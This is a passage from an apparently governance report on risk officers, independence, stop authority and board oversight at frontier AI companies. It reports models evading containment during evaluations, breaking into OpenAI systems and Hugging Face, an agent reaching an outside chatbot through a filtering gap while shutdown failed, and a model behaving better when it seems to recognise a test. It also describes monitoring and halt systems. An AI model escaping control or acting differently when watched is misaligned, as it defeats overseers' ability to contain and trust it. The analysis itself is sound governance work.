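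Participants at the meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies might use to justify going further because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Such clauses seriously weaken any prepared action. In the example, the company might plan to wait six months for its security to be ready, then abandon the plan when a rival passes the eight-hour threshold. The officer should also forecast when the rival will pass it, so that the board can decide in advance whether the company would still wait.

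### OpenAI's chief futurist

OpenAI created a chief-level foresight title in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam joined OpenAI in 2017 and had worked there as a safety researcher.

In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam described the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI and telling people about it. Achiam had one colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet, who had worked in US national laboratories and the intelligence community. They planned to publish research and talk to experts, particularly about the unexpected ways AI might affect world events and other sciences. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded interview, Achiam called the role "novel and experimental" and hoped to publish something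 roughly every two weeks. Achiam also tried to join internal discussions about how OpenAI's technology would be used, to "give my two cents" and argue for the public interest.

That is influence, and someone with nearly nine years at a company may have a lot of it, but OpenAI's announcement of the post mentions no decision-making power. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, states that Achiam no longer had the right to review new products before launch, but names no source. The same article reported in July that Achiam would leave at the end of the month and that OpenAI had not said whether anyone would take over the title. Achiam, the first chief futurist, had held the post for about six months and gave no specific reason for leaving.

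By then OpenAI had hired Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that his work would cover the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. The team reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence on government. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Ball writes that the team's main question is how a free society should change to preserve people's rights once AI becomes far more powerful. He worries that governments will need people's consent less if machines can replace soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and says the work will require "a great deal of forecasting".

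Strategic Futures might affect OpenAI's own decisions more than the chief futurist did, because its remit includes internal governance. But its blog posts give only their authors' views, and Ball's description of the team mentions no thresholds or prepared actions. Other safety staff at OpenAI test new models. A company could employ an excellent futurist without making anyone responsible for noticing that a safeguard will be late.

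### Public posts in the United Kingdom and Wales

Governments also struggle to turn long-range warnings into action. In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a chief risk officer for the UK government in its report *Future Proof*. The report applied the three lines model to the state: ministries would own the risks, and the new officer's staff would be the second line. Later that year a House of Lords committee made a similar proposal in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in which the officer would head a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience.

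The government didn't create the post. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, it instead promised a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the others, and an annual statement to Parliament. Individual ministries kept responsibility for individual risks. The head of resilience sets guidance and encourages good practice, but this falls short of the independent challenge that both reports proposed. The government did extend its national risk assessment from two years ahead to five for accidents and natural hazards, though five years would still be too short for the bank with the encryption problem.

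The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to consider the needs of future generations, and it created a commissioner to advise them and monitor what they do. The commissioner can review how a public body makes its decisions and recommend changes. The body must publish its response. It must also take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the same aim.

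The commissioner can't block a decision or fine anyone. When the Welsh government planned a motorway around the city of Newport, Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, publicly opposed it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. Howe may have made that decision easier, but it is hard to know by how much.

A company could easily copy the duty to respond. If executives had to answer the officer's warnings in writing, with reasons, the board would at least see which ones they had rejected. The Welsh model suits decisions that take years, such as building a road. It gives less protection when a company can release a model within days of a warning, because the written response may arrive after the damage is done.

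### Are the forecasts good enough?

Long-range forecasts have a poor record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts over two decades and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. AI may be even harder to forecast. In the newsletter that announced Achiam's appointment, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, notes that experts disagree, "sometimes dramatically", about timelines and bottlenecks. An AI company also has a motive to predict that a dangerous ability is far away, because that lets it postpone spending on safeguards. On this view, an officer who relies on such forecasts will either waste money on false alarms or falsely reassure the board.

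A company needs much less accuracy to decide when to start work than to predict a date. In the example, the right decision was the same whether the threshold was nine, 12 or 18 months away. Suppose that starting on the new security today, instead of in six months, costs an extra $20 million. If the model reaches the threshold within 18 months, starting later makes the company wait six months longer, which costs $300 million at $50 million a month. Starting today is worthwhile if the chance of reaching the threshold within 18 months is more than about 7%, since 7% of $300 million is roughly $20 million. People who disagree by several years about the most likely date might all accept that the chance is at least 7%.

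That calculation assumes the company will wait, and it leaves out the harm to others if it doesn't. Baker makes a similar case for governments. The governments that do best may be those that understand the range of possibilities early enough to act, even if others predict the future more precisely.

The reply is convincing when a company can test an ability repeatedly and knows how to build the safeguard, but less so when the measurement is doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that many frameworks don't explicitly link a model's capabilities to their possible effects in the real world, so a model could cross a threshold without causing harm or do great damage below it. METR acknowledges that its own descriptions of risk tiers don't always include a way to measure them.

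The reply is weakest for gradual changes in society, such as the loss of political power that worries Ball. There is no obvious test for how much a government still needs its citizens' consent, and no single company could reverse the change by delaying a product. Scenarios can still help a board think about such a risk. The officer should enter the risk in the register with a review date and tell the board that the risk has no threshold.

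## Independence from research and product

When an officer tells the board that a safeguard will be late, the colleague whose plans are affected may object. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in frontier AI companies, which compete on capability and speed while deciding when their own models are too risky to release. According to the paper, this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Independence is meant to help the officer resist that pressure.

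### The parts of independence

Independence has six main parts, and an officer can have some without the others. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's draft *Deposit Takers (Risk Management) Standard 2027*, due to take effect in December 2028, covers most of them for banks and similar firms. To see what each part prevents, suppose an officer at an AI company thinks the tests on a new model were too easy, and the launch is two weeks away.

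Separation of duties means that the officer doesn't also run the work that creates the risk. An officer who was also head of research would be judging tests their own staff had designed, on a model they had promised to deliver. The New Zealand draft bars a CRO from holding any other leading role in the organisation, except in the smallest firms.

The reporting line determines who hears the officer's objections. An officer who reports to the head of research can raise an objection only with the person whose plans would suffer, and that person can leave it out of the next report to the board. The draft has a chief risk officer report to the chief executive, with access to the board. This is weaker than the direct reporting line to the board in the Basel guidelines.

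The way the officer is paid can make objecting expensive. An officer who holds $10 million of the company's shares would lose $500,000 if an objection led to a delay that cut the share price by 5%. Making the officer keep the shares for ten years would only partly solve this, because limited liability would still cap the officer's loss. A fixed salary would be simpler. The New Zealand draft allows risk staff to receive bonuses linked to financial performance, but the firm must have a clear policy on why and how it pays them.

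The officer's budget has to cover staff and, at an AI company, computing power. Testing a large model uses chips that researchers want for training. If the head of research allocates the chips, the officer's tests can be delayed until after the launch even if no one refuses to run them.

With direct access to information, the officer doesn't have to rely on a selection of the evidence. A summary might report that the model passed 48 of 50 tests, when the officer most needs to see the two failures. The officer also needs to be present when managers make decisions, because an objection has little effect once managers have told customers the launch date.

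Protection from dismissal supports every other part of the officer's independence, because a chief executive who can fire the officer at will can get round the rest. Under the New Zealand draft, a firm needs its board's approval before it removes its CRO. RBNZ's *Guidance Note Risk Management Standard* explains that this gives the CRO "some independence" from the chief executive and other senior managers. The protection is limited, since a board that usually agrees with the chief executive may approve the dismissal. An officer who expects the board to approve might soften a report before anyone threatens to fire them.

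### Measure 8.1 of the EU Code of Practice

Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, divides duties within AI companies into four responsibilities. These closely resemble the three lines model with the board's role added.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
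| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that may create the risk, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking that work, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a CRO, who must not also run those activities |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the processes are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with help from outside auditors where appropriate |

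A company that signs the Code must define these responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits its structure. The right-hand column shows one way to do so. A company that follows all of it, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to fulfil the Measure. A company with a different arrangement could presumably still fulfil the Measure, but would have to show how.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and even full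 adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The Act's own duties are binding. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists penalties that include fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, although the AI Office starts with technical discussions with companies.

Measure 8.1 is strong on separate duties but covers little else. Measure 8.2 deals with staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 mentions pay only in a list of examples of a healthy risk culture, alongside not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. None of the three Measures specifies whom the monitoring executive reports to or who may dismiss that executive. A company could therefore meet Measure 8.1 with an officer whom the chief executive appoints, pays and can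 dismiss at any time.

It is also unclear which kinds of research the monitoring executive may run. Leading research on detecting deception in models would probably be acceptable, but leading a team that also trains the company's commercial models probably wouldn't be, even if the team has "safety" in its name. Small and medium-sized companies need only one executive for support and monitoring, and the ban on also running research doesn't clearly apply to them. These lighter terms suit their budgets, but a company with few employees can still build a dangerous model.

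By late 2025, few companies had documented a mechanism that separated the people who assess risks from those who make the decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found none at most of the twelve companies it scored, and seven scored zero for involving internal audit. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies with the Code. xAI had a policy of naming risk owners, but the institute could not identify anyone who monitored those owners or any body that oversaw the process. Both comparisons rely mainly on published policies, which companies often revise, so some companies may have had better arrangements in practice.

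### The case for keeping safety inside research

Separating safety from research has drawbacks, which may be greater in AI than in banking. If a safety researcher works alongside the team training a model, the researcher might notice on Tuesday that the model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test, and the team could change the training data by Thursday. A separate office might learn of the problem two months later, from a report written just before the launch. Fixing it would mean repeating weeks of training, so everyone involved would have a reason to decide that the problem was tolerable.

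A risk office can also maintain its expertise more easily if it sits inside the research department. Even the people who build a new model often don't understand its behaviour well, and what they know goes out of date quickly. Good researchers may not want to join an office that mostly reviews other people's work, and those who do join may lose touch with the latest methods.

Many safeguards, such as the choice of training data, are part of a system's design. A head of research who is also responsible for safety can immediately change the design, assign engineers to the problem and pay for the computing power, while a separate officer has to persuade someone else to do these things.

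A separate office might weaken safety by giving researchers and directors the impression that someone else is dealing with it. Schuett reports the common criticism that the three lines model creates a false sense of security, and quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's summary: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Researchers who expect the officer to object may also stop sharing early results, leaving the officer with only finished reports.

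These are good reasons to keep safety engineers in research, but weaker reasons to let the head of research be the final judge of their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives two explanations for why companies' internal evaluations fall short: the companies don't fully understand the risks, and they have the wrong incentives. Working inside research improves understanding but does little about incentives. It can make the incentives worse, because members of close-knit teams tend to keep doubts to themselves and explain away warnings.

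Suppose the same researcher finds another problem ten days before the launch, and fixing it would take two months. The researcher's manager has promised the launch date and also decides who gets promoted. The researcher still has the expertise cited in the argument for integration, but now needs to be able to report the problem to someone who doesn't work for that manager.

The Code allows the engineers who design safeguards to stay in research, because reducing risk is part of ownership, while a separate executive checks the results. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) instead suggests that the second line can include the technical safety team as well as the security and legal teams. This gives the officer more expertise, but it could take safety engineers away from the daily work where they are most useful. A better compromise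 would be to leave most of them in research and give the officer a smaller technical team that can rerun the most important tests.

The officer's team should still spend plenty of time with researchers. RBNZ accepts in its guidance that risk managers commonly work closely with business units, provided they remain sufficiently independent. But some of the critics Schuett cites warn that second-line staff who are too close to profit-seekers can come to share their attitude to risk. The company could reduce this danger by moving the officer's staff between research teams every few months.

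Hiring the officer's staff from research causes a similar problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* warns that auditors who come from technical or safety teams may check controls they recently helped design, and recommends a cooling-off period. An engineer who joins the officer's team could likewise begin by reviewing models they had not worked on.

The case for full integration is strongest at a company whose leaders would act on bad news and only need to hear it sooner. A board can't easily tell whether it has such leaders, particularly if all its information comes from them.

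### Risk officers with two jobs in New Zealand

Small financial firms often combine risk management with another executive job. RBNZ (2026) reviewed risk management at nine deposit takers, using documents and site visits. Every bank had a dedicated chief risk officer. The non-bank deposit takers, a group that includes credit unions and building societies, had given the work to executives such as the chief executive, chief financial officer or general counsel. Where someone held two jobs, the firms did not actively assess whether this created a conflict of interest.

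A conflict of interest can affect decisions at an AI company without anyone intending it. A finance chief who is also responsible for risk may save money by not hiring another risk analyst, and see this as an ordinary budget decision. If nobody has written down that the two jobs conflict, no one else will know to check that decision. The conflict is probably worse for a head of research who is also responsible for safety, because the research creates the risk.

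The review doesn't show that double roles led to larger losses. The sample was small, and the non-bank firms also lacked internal audit, so it is hard to blame their problems on double roles alone. Having a dedicated CRO did not guarantee independence either. Most of the nine firms struggled to keep the first and second lines apart, mainly because they had too few people and staff were unsure of their roles. The CROs' expertise ranged from very little to a great deal, and they did not always get training.

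RBNZ responded by tolerating some double roles but not others. Under the draft rule, the smallest deposit takers may give their CRO other executive duties. The guidance says these should not include conflicting jobs, such as chief executive or chief financial officer, two of the combinations the review had found. One executive may not be responsible for risk, compliance and internal audit together. A small AI or biotechnology company could follow the same approach by giving the work to its general counsel, for example, instead of its head of research. The general counsel would need enough time for it and access to someone who understands the technology.

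### Three organisation charts

An AI company could put one executive in charge of both research and safety, appoint a separate safety officer who reports to the chief executive, or have that officer report to the board as well. The table compares these structures with the Code's four responsibilities, assuming the company also has a suitable board committee and an internal audit team.

| Chart | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
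|---|---|---|---|---|
| One executive for research and safety | Possible, but the board may hear only one account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate officer under the chief executive | Possible, but the chief executive may filter the officer's reports | Yes, by the head of research | Yes | Yes |
| Officer who also reports to the board | Yes, with information directly from the officer | Yes, by the head of research | Yes | Yes |

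An executive who runs both research and safety can own the risk but does not meet the Code's condition for monitoring. The executive can act quickly and has the engineers to do it, but disagreements between safety and speed may never come into the open. If the executive moves half of the testing staff to product work before a launch, this looks like normal management, and nobody has to record an objection. Internal audit might discover months later that the tests were shorter than company policy required, but customers would already be using the model.

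A separate officer under the chief executive can meet all four responsibilities in theory. The officer attends executive meetings, hears about plans early and can get a quick decision from a chief executive who takes the risk seriously. But the chief executive also manages the head of research and has to answer to investors for growth. The chief executive could ask for a milder report or hold it back until after a product launch. If the chief executive overrules the officer a few times, researchers will learn that they can ignore the officer too.

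In the New Zealand review, dedicated CROs reported to the chief executive but also dealt regularly with the board's risk committee, which is close to reporting to the board as well. RBNZ expects a CRO to have a secondary reporting line to the committee, private sessions with it and individual meetings with its chair. It found that firms had not always documented the secondary line, and a new chief executive could easily let an undocumented one lapse.

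An officer who also reports to the board is the best choice for a frontier AI company, because no single executive can then easily keep a concern from the directors. This arrangement can still fail if the directors are slow or don't understand what they hear. Most of the risk committees in New Zealand met quarterly, and some added meetings for urgent issues. If meetings are 13 weeks apart, a concern that arises at a random time waits six and a half weeks on average, and the company could release the model in that time. The officer therefore needs the right to call a meeting at short notice, and the committee needs at least one member who can follow the technical argument.

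Reporting to the board may also make the chief executive and the researchers trust the officer less. If they think every early doubt will reach the directors, they may share fewer doubts. The officer can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which kinds of concern must go to the board, and by showing the chief executive each report before sending it. The chief executive could add comments but not change the text. If the concern is about the chief executive, the officer should go to the committee first.

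## The power to stop a project and who can overrule it

An officer who reports to the board can object to a launch, but the launch will still go ahead unless someone has the power to stop it. Stop authority is the formal power to delay or halt a project, a release or a training run, and officers can have different degrees of it or none.

### Five kinds of power

If the officer at an AI company thinks the tests on a new model missed a way to use it for cyberattacks, the officer's options depend on which of these powers the company has granted.

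| Power | What the officer can do | Who can overrule the officer | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offer an opinion | The manager in charge, by ignoring it | None, unless the officer keeps one |
| Required consultation | Give an opinion before managers may decide | The executive who decides, after reading the opinion | The opinion and, if the rules require one, a written reply |
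| Joint approval | Withhold a signature that the project needs | Nobody, unless the rules name someone, such as the board | Both signatures, or one signature and a refusal |
| Veto | Forbid a project that others have approved | The board or its risk committee | The refusal, the reasons and any decision to overturn it |
| Emergency halt | Stop work at once, before anyone has all the facts | Whoever may restart the work, ideally after a review | A log of who stopped the work, when, and why it resumed |

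Joint approval and a veto both let the officer block a launch alone, but they differ when the officer does nothing. If an officer is too overworked to review six models, all six wait for a signature under joint approval but launch under a veto. Joint approval is therefore safer for decisions that are hard to reverse, but it would be tiresome for small ones.

An emergency halt needs much less evidence than a veto because it lasts only a short time. An officer who suspects that a model has got onto the internet shouldn't have to prove it before stopping the model.

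A duty to reply in writing, like the one in Wales, makes even the weaker powers more useful. A head of research who has to give reasons may think harder about the decision, and internal audit can check those reasons later.

A group with an important-sounding role may have little power to stop a project. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group has no veto, because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, by contrast, one named officer shares in making the decision.

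### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The post of Responsible Scaling Officer dates from the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to appoint the officer and to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

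Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024, when the company announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would take over. Both had another senior job, so neither was strictly a dedicated officer. Under the EU Code's suggested division of duties, the executive who monitors a risk must not also run the activities that create it, and a chief science or technology officer at an AI company probably does. But a co-founder who understands the models is harder for a chief executive to ignore than a newly hired compliance manager.

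The current duties appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was apparently still the latest version in early December. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy and must:

- propose changes to the policy as needed;
- approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
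- oversee how the company implements the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources;
- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
- make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it.

Only the duty to approve decisions clearly gives the officer the power to stop something. Reviewing contracts could make that power easier to use. If a contract promised a customer a new model by March, the officer could ask for a clause allowing a delay, before anyone had a reason to resist one.

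Judgement calls matter more than they did in 2023 because Anthropic's policy now contains fewer fixed rules. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

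Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

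Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. An officer who wants to stop a model will therefore usually have to persuade others that stopping is right, whereas the 2023 policy would have supplied a rule. The point about competitors is serious, but a chief executive under pressure can dispute an officer's judgement more easily than a written promise, so the officer's signature has become a more important safeguard.

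### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The approval normally takes four steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
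3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the comments. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any plans to develop or deploy models that follow from it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with the right to elect most of the directors.

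The board and the trust therefore hear about the decision after the two executives have made it. The policy sets no waiting period between approval and action, so a director with doubts might have to ask the company to withdraw a model that customers are already using.

Both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if a marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. "Marginal risk analysis" is Anthropic's term for an argument that its own model adds little danger given what other developers are doing. For example, Anthropic could make this argument about a new model that could help someone make a biological weapon if a rival already sells a model that gives much the same help.

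A second check makes sense there, because two careless companies could each use the other as an excuse. But the policy doesn't specify who decides when the role is major. The chief executive and the officer would presumably decide, and they could avoid the extra approvals by giving more weight to a different argument. Directors and trustees could object once they received the report, but by then it might be too late.

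The policy also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The most natural reading is that both must approve a new model, so either can block it. But if the officer wants to withdraw a model already on sale and the chief executive doesn't, it presumably stays on sale. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them, either. If the chief executive has these powers, they could end a deadlock by replacing the officer with someone more agreeable. A better rule would send any disagreement to the board within, say, five days, and block the release until the board had decided.

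Anthropic doesn't issue a Risk Report with every release. If it launches a model between two reports, the officer's power over that model comes from the general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and the policy doesn't define "relevant".

Staff who suspect that someone has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or by name, to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. When a complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. These rules prevent the officer from being the only judge of a complaint against them, but they may not help an employee who thinks the officer made a bad decision without breaking the policy.

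External reviewers can comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports but can't stop a project. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the omissions are significant enough to require a review. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

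### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026, both times after a model escaped a restricted environment. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models evaded controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.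 OpenAI's second stated reason for slowing down was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when an AI agent in training used a gap in the network's filtering to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. US lawmakers were pushing for AI "kill switches" at the time, as Stan notes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

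Since August, OpenAI's most serious alerts had gone to its safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was in that category, the run should have ended about two hours earlier. The power to halt work is effective only if the people who hold it act promptly and the mechanism works.

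The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Before restarting, it planned to confirm that its fixes worked and complete more tests in which people or models tried to break them. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new training run instead.

These pauses show that a leading AI company can stop valuable work for days or weeks, at what OpenAI called "great cost and delays". They are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a warning alone, since something had already gone wrong in both cases.

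*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. It isn't clear whether Jain could have delayed the release if the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted to go ahead. The decision was easier than usual because Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown and AI executives were due to meet the US president the next day.

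### OpenAI's system for halting jobs and reviewing each stage

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs researchers use to run models and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of a model in training. Depending on the danger, they raise an alert or pause the training job directly by sending its identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the system finds that the job no longer has permission to run and refuses the request. The pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system briefly stores permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

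If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. That makes a failure like the one in September less likely, because a fault now stops the work instead of letting it continue. It also means researchers don't need to build a stop function into each program. Control Room cannot undo what a model did before the halt, such as sending a file to someone outside the company.

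OpenAI has only partly disclosed who may order a halt. The monitoring software can halt a job, and the three teams that receive the most serious alerts are expected to. It is unclear whether one team can act if the other two disagree, or who may restart a job. A chief executive who could restart a job at any time without giving reasons could in effect overrule everyone.

OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that the company may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is weak. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the board's safety and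 security committee oversees them.

The review before staff use matters more than it may seem, because once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would stop unless researchers justified continuing it, much as a launch that needs joint approval waits for a signature.

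### Sharma's test and the cost of a 90-day delay

Formal authority to stop a project may not last through a quarter of poor financial results. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a three-part test for whether it would. Sharma, who helps write international AI standards, wrote the article for investors two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus.

A company should specify who can pause a project, what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work restarts and who can override the pause. Anyone who overrides a pause should record their name and reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't proceed without first explaining why.

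The company also needs enough money to get through the delay. Before approving a launch, the board should ask the chief financial officer to estimate how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers, forecasts and pay. Sharma treats the 90 days as a stress test, since a real delay might be much shorter or longer.

When someone bypasses the rules, the organisation should promptly report it to the responsible board committee, with a plan to correct what went wrong. Unauthorised overrides should carry clear penalties.

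Anthropic meets some of the first part because its policy names the people who approve a Risk Report. Sharma calls Anthropic's safeguards substantive but asks who would settle disagreements among management, the board and the trust, and who would make sure the company had every required approval before proceeding. OpenAI published conditions for restarting work in September, though it is less clear who could have overridden the pause.

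Suppose an AI company has reserved chips for a new model that would bring in $500 million a month. During a delay, the chips would sit idle but still cost $300 million a month. These figures are invented.

| | Per month | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Idle computing | $300m | $0.9bn |
| Lost sales | $500m | $1.5bn |
| Total | $800m | $2.4bn |

The true cost would probably be lower. Some customers would wait for the model instead of buying from a rival, and the company would save $450 million if researchers could use half of the chips for other work. Penalties in customer contracts would raise the cost. A company with $131 billion on hand, as Anthropic had when it filed its prospectus, could easily pay $2.4 billion, but one with $3 billion and a loan to repay next month couldn't, so its officer could seldom use a formal power to stop a launch.

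Executives also have a personal reason to argue with the officer if they lose their bonuses when sales fall $1.5 billion short. The board could avoid this by lowering the bonus targets by the amount of sales lost to a safety delay.

Whether the delay is worth $2.4 billion depends on whose losses count. In the earlier example of limited liability, a catastrophe cost the world $50 trillion but cost the company only the $100 billion it was worth. For the world, the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. For the company, it has to lower the chance by 2.4 percentage points, 500 times as much.

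### Needless stops and unused powers

An officer with strong powers might use them too often. People would blame the officer for a disaster, but hardly anyone would notice that a delayed model had been safe, so the officer has a reason to be overcautious. Ten needless delays of 90 days would cost the company in the example $24 billion, and customers would miss out on any benefits the models could have brought. A less careful competitor might take the lead in the meantime, as Anthropic fears. Managers might also avoid the officer, for instance by calling a release a "preview" so that it didn't need approval.

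Short stops are much cheaper. In the example, halting a training run for a day wastes about $10 million of computing, and delaying the launch for two weeks costs roughly $370 million. The officer alone could have the power to impose a stop of up to two weeks, while anything longer would need the consent of a board committee. If the committee failed to meet in time, the stop should continue, because otherwise the directors could end it by not meeting.

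The opposite danger is that the officer never uses the power. Five years without a stop might mean that managers fix problems early because they know the officer can refuse, or that the officer approves everything. The board can't tell which from the number of stops, so it should ask how often an objection led to more tests, a later date or a narrower release. If the officer has approved 60 launches without changing any of them, the officer is probably contributing little.

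Lack of use can also hide technical faults. A company could test its emergency halt every month on a harmless job and time how long the job takes to stop. This could reveal a broken shutdown before the company needs it for a model that has already reached the internet.

When a frontier AI company faces a decision that is hard to reverse, failing to stop a dangerous project seems a greater risk than stopping a safe one. The executives have strong commercial reasons to go ahead, and the company would bear only a small part of the worst losses. The officer's approval should therefore be required before the company starts a large training run, gives a new model to staff or releases it to the public, with the board settling any disagreement. Needless stops are the bigger problem for decisions the company can easily undo, such as a change to a chatbot's menus, so there the officer need only advise.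 The emergency halt should cover every running model, and more than one person should be able to use it without first asking the chief executive.

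## Oversight of the officer and personal accountability

If the officer refuses to approve a release and the chief executive disagrees, the board has to decide. It can do so properly only if the directors hear the officer's side in time and can overrule the chief executive in practice. Somebody also has to check the officer, who might approve a dangerous project out of loyalty or exhaustion.

### What only a board can do

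An officer with a veto can stop a launch but can't do much about a chief executive who keeps cutting the safety budget, whereas the board can dismiss that chief executive. The board also sets the risk appetite, so if the officer estimates that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the directors decide whether that is acceptable.

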